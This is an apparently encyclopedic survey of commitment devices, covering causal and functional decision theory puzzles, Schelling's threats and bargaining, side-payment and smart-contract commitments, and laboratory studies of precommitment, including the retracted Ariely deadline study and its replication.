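A side bet would save the agent its $0.20. It could expect to gain at most $2 from a box, so if on Monday it agreed to forfeit more than that for buying one, it would refuse both boxes on Tuesday and pay nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the agent cannot make such agreements, so a defender of CDT could say about this buyer what Arntzenius and colleagues say about Eve. That defence is harder to make for the one-day version, because it has no earlier stage at which the agent could make an agreement.

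#### Replies on behalf of CDT

The seller needs to be only slightly better than chance at predicting the buyer, though a causal theorist might deny that anyone could predict the buyer well enough. If the seller is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.40 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT agent still values at least one box at $1.20 or more, while the box the agent buys holds only $0.96 on average. People are at least that predictable in some games. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer were a deterministic program, a seller who could read its source code could predict it perfectly.

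The buyer could choose a box by tossing a coin, and would make money on average if the seller couldn't foresee the result. But the seller can deter this by emptying both boxes if she sees a coin.

Some causal theorists add a test called ratifiability, which allows only choices that still look best to an agent that knows it will make them. No choice passes in Adversarial Offer if the buyer can't randomise. A buyer that knows it will buy the first box expects the money to be in the second, and a buyer that knows it will buy nothing expects both boxes to contain money.

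A more promising repair lets the agent use several probability estimates at once and judge each option by the estimate least favourable to it. On one estimate the first box is probably empty, and on another the second is, so the agent buys neither. The agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so pays $1,000 more on any estimate. But the repair gives up the usual assumption that a rational agent has one definite set of probabilities.

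A causal theorist can also accept the loss and deny that it matters. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this odd, because one of the main arguments for maximising expected utility is that people who don't will accept sets of bets that are certain to lose money.

### Newcomb Insurance

Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* contains another two-stage problem. The first stage is a Newcomb problem with an empty transparent box and an opaque box that holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. The agent wins $25 or loses $75 by betting that it was right, and wins $75 or loses $25 by betting that it was wrong.

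| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is right 90% of the time, betting on the forecast gains $15 on average and betting against it loses $15. Any sensible agent that reaches the second stage therefore bets that the forecast was right. The agent knows this in advance, so under CDT it should take one box if it thinks the predictor probably expected that, and both boxes otherwise. But whether it takes one box or both, an agent that bets on the forecast gets $50 less than if it had made the opposite choice at both stages, whatever the predictor expected.

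The best-known argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that anyone who takes only one could have had $1,000 more. Ahmed argues that causal theorists can't rely on this argument if their own theory recommends a pair of choices that is certain to pay $50 less than another pair. Schwarz replies in a blog post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future choices like those of another person. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each person does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Each can truthfully say that a better outcome existed, but neither could have brought it about alone.

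A commitment device might make things worse in this problem. A CDT agent that is confident the predictor expected it to take one box would like to bind itself to bet against the forecast and then take both boxes, expecting to get $175 instead of $125. But if the predictor is also right about 90% of the agents who do this, they lose $5 on average, while those who take one box and bet on the forecast gain an average of $105.

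The agent may not be able to settle on such a plan. Neal points out that as the agent leans towards taking both boxes, it should come to think that the predictor expected this, which makes taking one box and betting against the forecast look better. Once it leans towards one box, the same reasoning favours taking both again. Neal imagines the agent pressing a button that switches its choice back and forth until a hidden timer runs out. The final choice would be close to random, and an agent that realised this would have little reason to trust the forecast. He concludes that prediction in Newcomb Insurance, unlike in the ordinary Newcomb problem, would require some fantastic method, such as simulating the agent's thoughts. A similar doubt might apply to Adversarial Offer, where leaning towards one box is a reason to switch to the other.

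### Keeping to a plan without a device

In Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice, a resolute agent can have a reason to carry out a plan because it adopted the plan, even if a fresh calculation would favour something else. Arntzenius and colleagues deny that plans have this authority. A resolute Eve decides on ten pieces and stops after the tenth, and a resolute buyer decides on Monday to refuse both of the seller's offers and does so.

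David Gauthier, who argued that it is rational to drink Kavka's toxin, reached a similar position by comparing dispositions. In 1986 he proposed that a disposition to choose is rational if the agent could not expect to do better with any other. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, groups these views with Meacham's and compares them with testing a medicine. An experimenter who fixed the contents of Newcomb's boxes and varied what agents take would find that taking both yields an extra $1,000. An experimenter who instead varied the agents' decision theories, and let the predictor examine the agents, would find that those whose theory recommends one box tend to become millionaires, even if the boxes were transparent. Greene thinks both experiments measure causes and effects, and that philosophers disagree about which experiment matters. The second shows which theory benefits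 the agents who follow it, but a critic such as Levy can still reply that a useful theory of rationality may be false.

Resolute choice doesn't cover every case, because an agent that judges plans only by what they cause will still take both boxes from a predictor that made its forecast before the agent was born. Oesterheld and Conitzer raise a further difficulty for a version of CDT that follows whatever policy it would have chosen before its first decision. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. On Thursday, a policy of taking one box could still influence the scan, so under this version the agent should take one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would come after the scan, and it should take both. The number of boxes it should take surely shouldn't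 depend on whether it had an earlier choice about a peppermint. This version also doesn't prevent the loss in the one-day Adversarial Offer, where there is only one decision.

Functional decision theory (FDT), set out in *Functional Decision Theory* in 2017, doesn't require an earlier plan. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure. Because a good forecast depends on that same procedure, the agent asks which output would lead to the best results, including those that come through the forecast. It takes one box even from the predictor that acted before its birth. Under updateless decision theory, a closely related theory developed by the researcher Wei Dai, an agent follows the policy that would have seemed best before it learned what it now knows. Under both theories, Parfit's hitchhiker should pay once the driver has brought him home, and an agent should turn down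 the boxes in Adversarial Offer.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, argues against CDT without relying on earlier commitments. Two identical, deterministic programs run in identical rooms far apart. Each can either send the other $1 million or keep $1,000 for itself. CDT recommends keeping the $1,000, since neither program can influence the other. But they are bound to make the same choice, so each will end up with either $1,000 or $1 million. Carlsmith thinks they should obviously send the money, and that the argument is just as good at the moment of choice as it was the day before.

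### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case called Bomb to show what is wrong with FDT. In a version from a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, the last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover the living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there only if it predicted that the person would take the right-hand box on seeing it. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

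Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left-hand box is worth adopting unless a terrible death is about 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. The predictor will almost certainly foresee the choice and leave that box empty, so the person avoids the cleaning with only a one-in-10²⁴ chance of dying. FDT therefore recommends the left-hand box, even when the person can see the bomb.

MacAskill considers this a decisive objection, and the post reports that Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper, called such advice "insane". FDT's defenders can correctly point out that people who follow it will almost never find a bomb in the box, but this doesn't help someone who does find one.

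#### A theory of commitment

The 2026 post tries to keep FDT's advice without calling it rational to burn to death. It starts from the widely shared view that committing oneself before a forecast can be worthwhile. If so, people could commit now to doing, in every future case, whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. The post calls this "the great commitment". People who make it will act as FDT recommends, but they can take the bomb out of loyalty to their past selves while regarding the choice as irrational. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study when people should force their later selves to be irrational.

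A commitment of this kind comes too late for forecasts already made. The post replies that nobody has yet predicted ordinary people accurately enough for this to matter. A more practical difficulty is that the great commitment is not an external device. It resembles a resolution to get up early, the post's own example, and people often break resolutions far easier to keep than this one. The post admits that whether anyone could keep the commitment in such a case is an empirical question.

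Its anonymous narrator also prefers a different account and doubts that the new one can avoid questions about what is real. Wei Dai objected in the comments that it gives up too soon on finding an account of rationality under which people should always simply do what is rational.

### What each side must accept

Causal decision theorists have to accept that a rational agent can knowingly take a loss and that commitment devices will sometimes come too late to help. Their standard reply in Newcomb's problem is that a predictor who rewards irrational people will make irrational people rich. Meacham finds this reply consistent but unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept causal decision theory. It is even less convincing in Adversarial Offer, where the agent could keep all its money by declining the offer.

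Those who think a rational agent needs no outside device have to accept that it should sometimes choose the smaller of two payoffs when it can see both. Carlsmith does not think this defeats their view. In reply to a reader, he agreed that if a commitment removes the choice, the hitchhiker at the cash machine never chooses to lose money. But people usually think of keeping a promise as a choice, and an agent with no outside device still has that choice. Carlsmith is more troubled by the question of how much an agent should pretend not to know when it asks what it would have committed to. The answer can change which policy looks best, and he sees no clear way to settle it.

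Meacham's cohesive decision theory also has a problem with people who don't reliably do what it recommends. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Ordinary decision theory accounts for her likely lapse and recommends staying at home. Cohesive theory ranks complete strategies as though she would follow them. The best strategy is to go to the bar and not drink, so the theory recommends going, even though she believes she will probably drink there.

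## Binding oneself to influence other players

Even an agent with perfect resolve may need an outside device, because other people can't see its resolve. Schelling observed that a shrewd negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as someone who really is stubborn. The house buyer in his example solves this problem with a bet that makes a higher price unaffordable. Similarly, an army that burns the bridges behind it can no longer retreat, so an enemy that was counting on its retreat has to reconsider. Schelling later recalled that he hit on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

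### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and a driver who swerves loses face. According to an article in the New Statesman, it could be rational to pretend to be drunk or even throw the steering wheel out of the window. The table gives one possible set of payoffs, with driver A's first.

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
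| A drives straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If neither can tell what the other will do, they may each settle into driving straight one time in ten, a rate that neither gains by changing alone. Each driver's expected payoff is then −0.1, and they crash in one game out of a hundred.

Suppose A makes a side bet that it will lose a stake if it swerves. Driving straight is already better for A when B swerves. When B drives straight, A gets −10 by crashing and −1 minus the stake by swerving. Any stake above 9 therefore makes driving straight better for A whatever B does. If B sees the bet, B must choose between −1 and −10, so it swerves. A gets 1 and never pays the stake. Throwing away the steering wheel has the same effect, since removing an option works like an unlimited stake.

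A stake of 5 is less reliable. A then drives straight only if it thinks B is less than 60% likely to drive straight. If A knows that B is confident A will swerve, A still swerves and also loses the 5.

If B doesn't see the bet, A gains nothing from it, since A could have driven straight without one. Against a B who drives straight one time in ten, A now expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, the same as before, but the chance of a crash has risen from 1% to 10%. The bet makes A worse off if B expects A to swerve and plans to drive straight, because A then gets −10 instead of −1. In that case, A should bet only if the chance that B will notice is greater than 9/11, or about 82%.

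### When both sides commit

If both drivers bet before either has seen the other's bet, they crash. Deciding whether to bet is itself a game of chicken, because a driver gets 1 if only that driver bets and −10 if both do.

Schelling described the same danger in bargaining by letter. Suppose a signed offer is irrevocable, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer may sign at $16,000 while the seller signs at $19,000, and the sale then fails even though many prices would have suited them both. Each has to consider that the other's letter may already be in the post. Someone everybody knows to be unreachable may have the advantage, because news of a rival's commitment can't deter them. In chicken, this would be a driver wearing a blindfold that the other driver can see.

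Once both sides have committed, both want a way out, but each wants the other to give in. Drivers who made side bets might still persuade a counterparty to release one of them, but nobody can release drivers who have removed their steering wheels.

### Threats and promises

A's bet commits it to driving straight whatever B does, whereas a threat commits someone to act only if the other side misbehaves, and the act usually hurts both. Schelling pointed out that the threatener has no reason to carry out the threat, before the event or after. The benefit comes from being believed, so giving up control can help. Someone who visibly carries explosives that any attack would set off may deter attackers better than someone who could still choose not to detonate them. Similarly, a small force of troops that cannot escape makes a country's threat to fight more believable.

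The size of an automatic threat matters when the device can go off by accident. If the threat always works, it is never carried out, so making it larger does no harm. Schelling thought a threat was too large only if its size made it hard to believe. But suppose an automatic threat prevents an otherwise certain attack that would cause the defender a loss of 5, and has a 1% chance of misfiring. If a misfire causes a loss of 100, the expected loss is 1 and the threat is worthwhile. If it causes a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 10, and the defender would do better to accept the attack.

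A threat should also leave little room for judgement. If a threat fails to deter, both sides would like to avoid the punishment and can use any vagueness in the terms as an excuse. The other side can foresee this, which makes the threat less credible. Schelling therefore suggested threatening to punish visible acts, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it, even if those acts do no harm.

People can also bind themselves to guard against threats. A time lock on a bank vault makes it pointless to threaten the staff, as long as robbers know about it. Schelling gave the example of a rule at Yale that barred instructors from changing a recorded grade, which protected them from pressure by students.

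Promises raise the same problem when one side has to act first. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to free a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner might solve this by doing something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then threaten to reveal it if the prisoner talked. The law usually offers a less desperate way to make a promise believable. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations, and it is valuable because nobody would lend to a company they couldn't sue for failing to repay.

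### Hiring someone else to play

A player can also commit by handing the decision to someone with different incentives. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper on conditional commitments, describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a commitment device and gives salespeople, lawyers and sports agents as examples. In chicken, A might hire a chauffeur who will lose a year's pay for swerving.

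Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, studied games in which every player can hire an agent and everyone knows the terms of every contract. They showed that any Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one where no player can be made better off without making another worse off, can become the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player would gain by changing its plan at any stage, including stages the players never reach. Every outcome of chicken except the crash is Pareto optimal, so suitable contracts could lead both chauffeurs to swerve, or either one to win. The result does not establish which of these outcomes the players would reach.

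Secret contracts are much weaker. A could tell B that the chauffeur will lose a year's pay for swerving and then sign an ordinary contract, so B has little reason to believe the announcement. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that contracts other players can't observe don't serve as commitments, in terms of Nash equilibrium outcomes, if two conditions hold. The employer and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone must know that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent, such as getting the agent to work hard and sharing the risk.

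Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. In that case, terms an employer includes only to motivate or insure the agent may also commit the agent in the game. For example, suppose no chauffeur will take the job unless the employer covers the cost of accidents. The other driver can then expect the chauffeur to be bold without seeing the contract. Schelling had made a similar point about drivers who meet at a crossing, where the formal winner might be whoever first becomes fully and visibly insured. No company would then insure the other driver.

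### Paying the other players

Players could also try to change each other's behaviour by promising money. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, final version 2005), Jackson and Wilkie studied this under conditions that seem ideal for cooperation. Everyone knows all the payoffs, contracts cost nothing to write, and courts can observe every act and enforce every promise. Before the game, the players simultaneously announce what they will pay each other for each combination of acts. They can promise rewards but can't threaten to take anything from each other.

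In the paper's main example, A and B can each contribute to a project that benefits both. A contribution costs the contributor 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player, and a second is worth another 3. The table shows each player's payoff under three sets of promises.

| Who contributes | No promises | Each promises 2 for the other's contribution | A switches to paying 1.1 for any contribution |
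|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Only A | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Only B | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without promises, neither contributes. If each promises the other 2 for contributing, both are willing to do so, and they share the largest possible total, 4. But A can do better by instead promising B 1.1 for every contribution that *either* of them makes. The 1.1 that A would pay for its own contribution is a penalty that uses up most of the 2 B has offered, so A no longer wants to contribute. B still gains 0.1 by contributing. A gets 2.9 instead of 2, but the total falls from 4 to 3.

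B can manipulate the game in the same way, so the promises of 2 don't last. Jackson and Wilkie showed that an outcome in a two-player game can last only if each player gets at least as much as it could secure if it alone were allowed to make promises. Here each player could secure 3, but the total is never more than 4, so they can't both get that much. The players end up randomising over their promises, and the result is inefficient.

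The outcome depends on the exact payoffs. Mutual contribution would pass the test if the players got 3 each when both contribute, 1 each when neither does, and, when only one does, 0 for the contributor and 4 for the other. Jackson and Wilkie also found games in which the players would reach an efficient outcome if they couldn't make promises, but don't reach it when they can.

Chicken fails the test too. If only A could make promises, A could secure a payoff of 1 by promising to pay B 10 if A swerves. B could do the same if only B could make promises, but the two payoffs never add up to more than 0, so they cannot both get 1. When both can make promises, B can undo A's commitment by promising to pay the 10 back if A swerves.

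#### A third player

Undoing a commitment is harder with three players than with two. Suppose A promises to pay B and C 10 each if A swerves. To cancel the penalty, B would have to refund A the full 20 but would receive only 10. Jackson and Wilkie proved that with three or more players, every equilibrium of the original game can survive when players are able to make such promises. This includes bad equilibria, so adding a third player makes good outcomes possible but doesn't guarantee them.

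The third player does not have to take part in the game. Being ready to receive forfeits is enough to let A and B both contribute to the project. The counterparty in Schelling's bet has the same role and the same weakness. If B and the third player can act together, they can refund A's penalty at no cost to themselves as a group.

Jackson and Wilkie thought that having players take turns making offers would make little difference. *Alternate contracts for side payments* analysed two players who do take turns, and found that more efficient equilibria of a certain type survive than with simultaneous offers. Another remedy would be a contract between the players ruling out any further contracts, although someone would have to enforce it.

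### Commitments in computer code

In 1956, Schelling found it remarkable that there was "no simple, universal way for persons or nations to assume commitments". Blockchains now come fairly close to offering one, at least for commitments about money. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program stored on it that can hold funds and pay them out. Gudmundsson and Hougaard point out in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) that nobody can change such a contract once its owner has deployed it. Anyone can inspect its current state, so other players can see the commitment without trusting its owner.

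Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, modelled these contracts as option removal. They represent a game as a tree whose branches are the possible moves. A player who deploys a contract cuts away some of their own branches but must keep at least one move at every point. The main results concern finite games in which players deploy their contracts in a fixed order, each seeing the contracts deployed before their own.

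When only one player has a contract, that player gains the advantage of the leading firm in Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model, in which the leader commits first and its rival responds. The contract can include a threat that the other player would not otherwise believe. In one of Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's examples, the leader commits to an outcome disastrous for both players unless the follower accepts a loss of 1, which gives the leader a gain of 1. Being able to deploy a contract first never hurts the leader, because the leader can always choose a contract that imposes no restrictions.

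If the follower can deploy a contract too, the leader's contract can depend on the terms of the follower's. In chicken, the leader A can commit to driving straight even if B's contract commits B to doing the same. B reads this before deploying anything and does best to swerve. The fixed order prevents the crossed letters that worried Schelling, where each player commits before learning of the other's commitment, but it also lets A win by committing first.

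The leader has to work out which contract to deploy. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a fast method for games with two contracts where players can see all earlier moves. Its running time grows with the number of points in the game tree multiplied by the number of possible endings. With unlimited contracts, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so researchers expect no fast general method.

#### Promising to copy the other player

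Gudmundsson and Hougaard let all players commit at the same time. Each player chooses a rule that specifies its action for each possible combination of actions by the others. In the game of chicken there are four such rules: always swerve, always drive straight, copy the other driver, or do the opposite. An outcome can occur only if it is consistent with every player's rule.

If both drivers commit to copying each other, their rules are consistent with both swerving and with a crash. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of rules by the consistent outcome they like best, so each driver expects both to swerve, for a payoff of 0. Neither can gain by switching to another rule, because a driver who commits to going straight will make the other go straight too. Two drivers who couldn't settle on any outcome by promising money can therefore both swerve, if this optimistic assumption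 holds.

Copying is still a risky rule in chicken. If B drives straight, A has committed itself to a crash, whereas always swerving would have limited its loss to 1. Copying is safe in the shared project because A contributes only if B does, so A can never do worse than the 0 it would get if neither contributed. More generally, Gudmundsson and Hougaard proved that if playing safe is an equilibrium of the original game, safe rules can support any outcome that improves on it for everyone.

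Some commitments are incompatible. If A commits to matching B's choice and B commits to doing the opposite of A, no outcome satisfies both. Gudmundsson and Hougaard rank this case below every outcome that can occur, but as a convention, not as a prediction of what would happen.

They also sketch how the scheme could work in practice. Each player deposits the most it might have to invest. A coordinating contract collects the rules, computes a consistent outcome, makes the payments and returns whatever is left. This suits investments because the contract holds the money. It would suit chicken less well, because somebody would have to report whether a car had swerved, and that person could lie or take a bribe, like the referee of any other side bet.

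#### Attacks

Commitments that are easy to make can also help people exploit others. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) examines a game in which several vendors sell to one buyer. It calls a game "Stackelberg resilient" if being able to deploy contracts doesn't change how rational players behave, and shows that the vendors' game is not resilient, using an attack in which contracts depend on other players' contracts.

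Such contracts might hurt a buyer. Suppose two vendors sell popsicles that cost them 1 each, and a buyer would pay up to 3. Competition would normally push the price down to about 1. The first vendor deploys a contract that charges 3 if the second vendor also commits to 3, and charges 1 otherwise. The second vendor can't make money by undercutting, so it commits to 3. The buyer pays three times as much, even if the vendors don't trust each other.

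*Rational Censorship Attack* (2025) considers a contract that invites users to join a coalition against the same blockchain that enforces the contract. In the model, once somebody has posted it, the remaining users do best by joining and truthfully declaring how much power they have over the system, so posting it is rational too. The attack takes two rounds of messages, one to post the contract and one for everyone else to respond.

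## Laboratory experiments on choosing to be bound

An agent with present bias should sometimes choose to give up an option that it would otherwise take. Psychologists first produced this behaviour in the laboratory more than fifty years ago, using pigeons.

### Pigeons that removed a temptation

Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, let pigeons choose between eating grain for two seconds immediately and eating it for four seconds after a four-second wait. The birds always took the smaller meal. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two options. After a delay of *T* seconds, one option offered the same two meals and the other offered only the larger one. The pigeons chose the option with both meals when *T* was small, and then ate the smaller one, but chose the option with only the larger meal when *T* was large.

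A discount curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens out can explain the switch. Suppose a meal lasting *A* seconds and available after *D* seconds is worth *A*/(1 + *D*) to the bird. When the small meal is available immediately, it is worth 2 and the large one is worth 4/5 = 0.8. If both meals are delayed by another *T* seconds, they are worth 2/(1 + *T*) and 4/(5 + *T*), so the large meal is worth more whenever *T* exceeds 3. With Strotz's constant discounting, the added delay would never change which meal is worth more.

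In 1974 George Ainslie published an experiment in which ten pigeons could peck a key for a little food at once or leave it alone and get more food later. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then offered them a key of a different colour earlier in the trial, and pecking it kept the small, immediate reward from becoming available. Three of the ten birds pecked this key consistently. They stopped when it no longer had that effect, so they weren't pecking it just because they liked the colour.

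A pigeon can remove an option without knowing that it is impulsive or, in the terms used for people, without being sophisticated. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) argue in *Don't Let Me Do That!* that learning from rewards could be enough. A bird that has learned what each key leads to may value the large meal more while both meals are still some way off. They say it is unknown how much insight human precommitment needs.

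Kurth-Nelson and Redish also compared four reward-learning computer models meant to discount as animals do. Only one precommitted. It runs many learners side by side, each discounting at its own constant rate, and the average of their valuations comes close to the steep-then-flat curve. In this model, the most impulsive agents most strongly prefer to bind themselves, if enough time separates the commitment from the temptation. The model is also very sensitive to the far end of the curve, so two people whose choices give nearly the same estimate of impatience can differ completely in whether they should want a device. A single measure of impatience may therefore be a poor guide to who will ask for one.

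Pigeons will also commit themselves to a larger, later reward by choosing an arrangement that punishes them for taking a smaller, earlier one. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons that chose this arrangement could still take the smaller reward, unlike those in the 1972 experiment, and they occasionally did so and were punished.

### People waiting for a better picture

Human experiments often use money, which people don't consume at the moment they receive it. *Restricting Temptations* (Crockett, Braams and colleagues, 2013) used erotic pictures instead. In one study, 58 men did the task, and in a second, 20 men did it in a brain scanner. Each man could immediately see a picture he had rated slightly above neutral, or wait for one he had rated highly. All trials lasted equally long, so choosing the immediate picture saved no time.

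The tasks handled the wait differently. In the Willpower task, the lesser picture stayed available throughout the wait, and the man had to keep resisting it. In the Opt-Out task, he first decided whether to wait but could change his mind at any point. In the Precommitment task, he could remove the lesser picture and so bind himself to wait. In the Choice task, he chose between the two pictures at the start and couldn't reverse a decision to wait.

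Some men in the Opt-Out task decided to wait and then took the lesser picture anyway, more often when the wait was long. They had known its length from the start, so new information about the delay can't explain the change. In both studies, men waited for the better picture more often when they could precommit than in the Willpower or Opt-Out tasks. Precommitment also had an advantage over the Choice task in the larger study, but the difference was not significant in the smaller one. This mixed result is not surprising, because a decision to wait was binding in both the Precommitment and Choice tasks.

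Men who gave in more often during the Willpower task tended to gain more from precommitment, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.50 in the two studies. Part of this relationship comes from the way Crockett and colleagues measured the two things. They defined impulsiveness by how often a man gave in during that task, and they measured his gain partly against his results in the same task. A man who did badly in it by chance would therefore seem both more impulsive and more helped by precommitment.

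In scans, men's lateral frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, was more active when they made a binding decision to wait than when they made a revocable one. The region showed no clear response while they resisted temptation, which suggests that precommitment involves more than using willpower early.

It is unclear whether people in such tasks bind themselves because they fear a lapse. *Conquering the inner couch potato* compared two models of how people choose between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one. The model that included willpower fitted the choices no better than the simpler one. Its willpower estimates were about the same whether the researchers fitted it to what participants chose (0.49) or to the rewards they obtained (0.47). If participants had often given in during the wait, the two estimates should have differed. These participants may have precommitted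 for some other reason.

### Deadlines

*Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, reported the best-known experiments on self-imposed deadlines. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, after a failed replication and two analyses that found signs of tampering in the data, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*.

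The paper described two main studies. In the first, 99 professionals wrote three short papers, either to evenly spaced deadlines imposed on them or to deadlines they set themselves, and those with imposed deadlines supposedly got better grades. In the second, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three texts, each containing 100 errors. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. One group had a deadline every week, another set its own deadlines, and the third had to hand in everything on the last day. The paper reported that people willingly set themselves deadlines with penalties for being late, and that these deadlines helped, but less than evenly spaced ones imposed by someone else.

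In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) examined the data file for the proofreading study. The group with weekly deadlines had made 136.1 corrections on average and the last-day group 71.1. That difference is 2.5 standard deviations, larger than the height difference between men and women. In the last-day group, 18 of the 20 participants had made the same number of corrections on each of the three texts as another participant, and the matching participants' identification numbers were always ten apart. The data also failed some simple checks that the replication passed.

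| Check | 2002 data | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between corrections on different texts | 0.03 to 0.27 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Correlation between minutes spent on different texts | 0.05 to 0.17 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Correlation between ratings, such as liking and interest | −0.29 to 0.18 | 0.63 to 0.92 |
| Time estimates that were round numbers | 11.7% | 85% |

Someone who finds many errors in one text should find many in the next. People who estimate how long they worked usually give round numbers, such as 20 or 30 minutes, rather than 17 or 32. Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that the data were fabricated or severely altered to produce the published result. They also found evidence of manipulated grades in the first study. Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, found the evidence convincing and asked the journal to retract the paper. Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, acknowledged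 serious anomalies and wrote that his surviving records couldn't answer the questions about them.

#### The replication

Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated the proofreading study with 124 participants. They doubled the payment to 20 cents an error and the fine to $2 a day. Participants worked online and proofread nonsense essays generated by a program that imitates postmodern prose. The type of deadline made no detectable difference to the number of errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. A nearly identical experiment with 120 people a year earlier had produced the same result.

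Only about four in ten participants submitted all three texts, whereas the 2002 paper does not mention anyone dropping out. The group with evenly spaced deadlines completed the most, 52% of its texts, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. Hyndman and Bisin had chosen a sample large enough to detect differences as big as those in the original data. Those differences were very large, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from deadlines.

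In two other experiments that Hyndman and Bisin describe, deadlines did harm. Nicholas Burger, Gary Charness and John Lynham offered people $95 for logging 75 hours of study in a particular place over five weeks. More than 60% of those who could spread the hours as they liked succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. In an earlier experiment by Hyndman and Bisin, participants could not hand in a task after its deadline and got nothing for partial work. They tended to start shortly before the deadline and then found that the task took longer than they had expected.

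A strict deadline removes the option of working later, which these participants seem to have needed. In Hyndman and Bisin's earlier experiment, the problem was that participants misjudged the task, not their own β. An agent that knows exactly how prone it is to delay can still set a deadline that leaves too little time.

#### Wanting a deadline that doesn't help

Deadlines didn't improve performance in the replication, but people still wanted them. Among participants who could set their own, about nine in ten chose a binding deadline for each text. On average they set the three deadlines 11.6, 7.8 and 4.2 days before the end of the experiment. They didn't have to do this, and an early deadline could only expose them to fines.

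Bryan and colleagues point out that a person with standard preferences might be indifferent to a commitment contract if the future were certain, but would refuse one if it were even slightly uncertain. By that standard, nearly all of these participants expected to procrastinate. They may also have taken the offer of deadlines as a hint that sensible people set them. People in the gym study accepted contradictory contracts, which makes this second explanation hard to dismiss.

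Wertenbroch now distinguishes between whether people want costly limits on their own choices and whether such limits work. He considers the demand fairly robust, citing the replication and several field studies. The deadline experiments with trustworthy data give little reason to think the limits work. A high take-up rate would have been a very misleading guide to whether the deadlines were useful.

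### Dividing money between accounts

Savings experiments can vary how strict a device is while keeping everything else the same. In Sakong, Beshears and Choi's *Self Control and Liquidity*, each participant received money and divided it between an ordinary account and one or more commitment accounts. Participants could withdraw from the ordinary account at any time during the months-long experiment. The commitment accounts either charged a penalty for early withdrawals or restricted them, and the researchers assigned these terms at random.

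When commitment accounts paid the same interest as an ordinary account, people put more money into the ones that made early withdrawal harder, and the most into the one that banned it. Someone who expected to follow their plans without help would have had no reason to use a commitment account, because the ordinary one paid just as much and did not restrict withdrawals.

A penalty may attract less money than a ban because some people expect to withdraw despite the penalty. Suppose an account charges 10% for early withdrawals. A person who takes out $100 gets $90 now, while leaving it there feels like β × $100, so the penalty stops the withdrawal only if β is above 0.9. Someone who knows their β is 0.75 would expect to withdraw the money and lose $10. Preventing this would take a penalty of more than 25%, or a ban, which would work for any β.

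The ban also prevents withdrawals in an emergency. In the models described earlier, sophisticated agents can accept this and still prefer the strictest account, and the experiment supports that possibility. But participants were dividing money the researchers had just given them. They presumably still had their own savings and income to fall back on, so they gave up less flexibility than they would have by locking up their own reserves.

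The preference for strict accounts disappeared when the commitment account paid more interest than the ordinary one. A likely reason is that the higher rate also attracts people who don't want to be bound, and their preference for easy access could cancel out other people's preference for strictness. If so, a bank that pays extra interest on a locked account would struggle to tell from its deposits how many customers value the lock.

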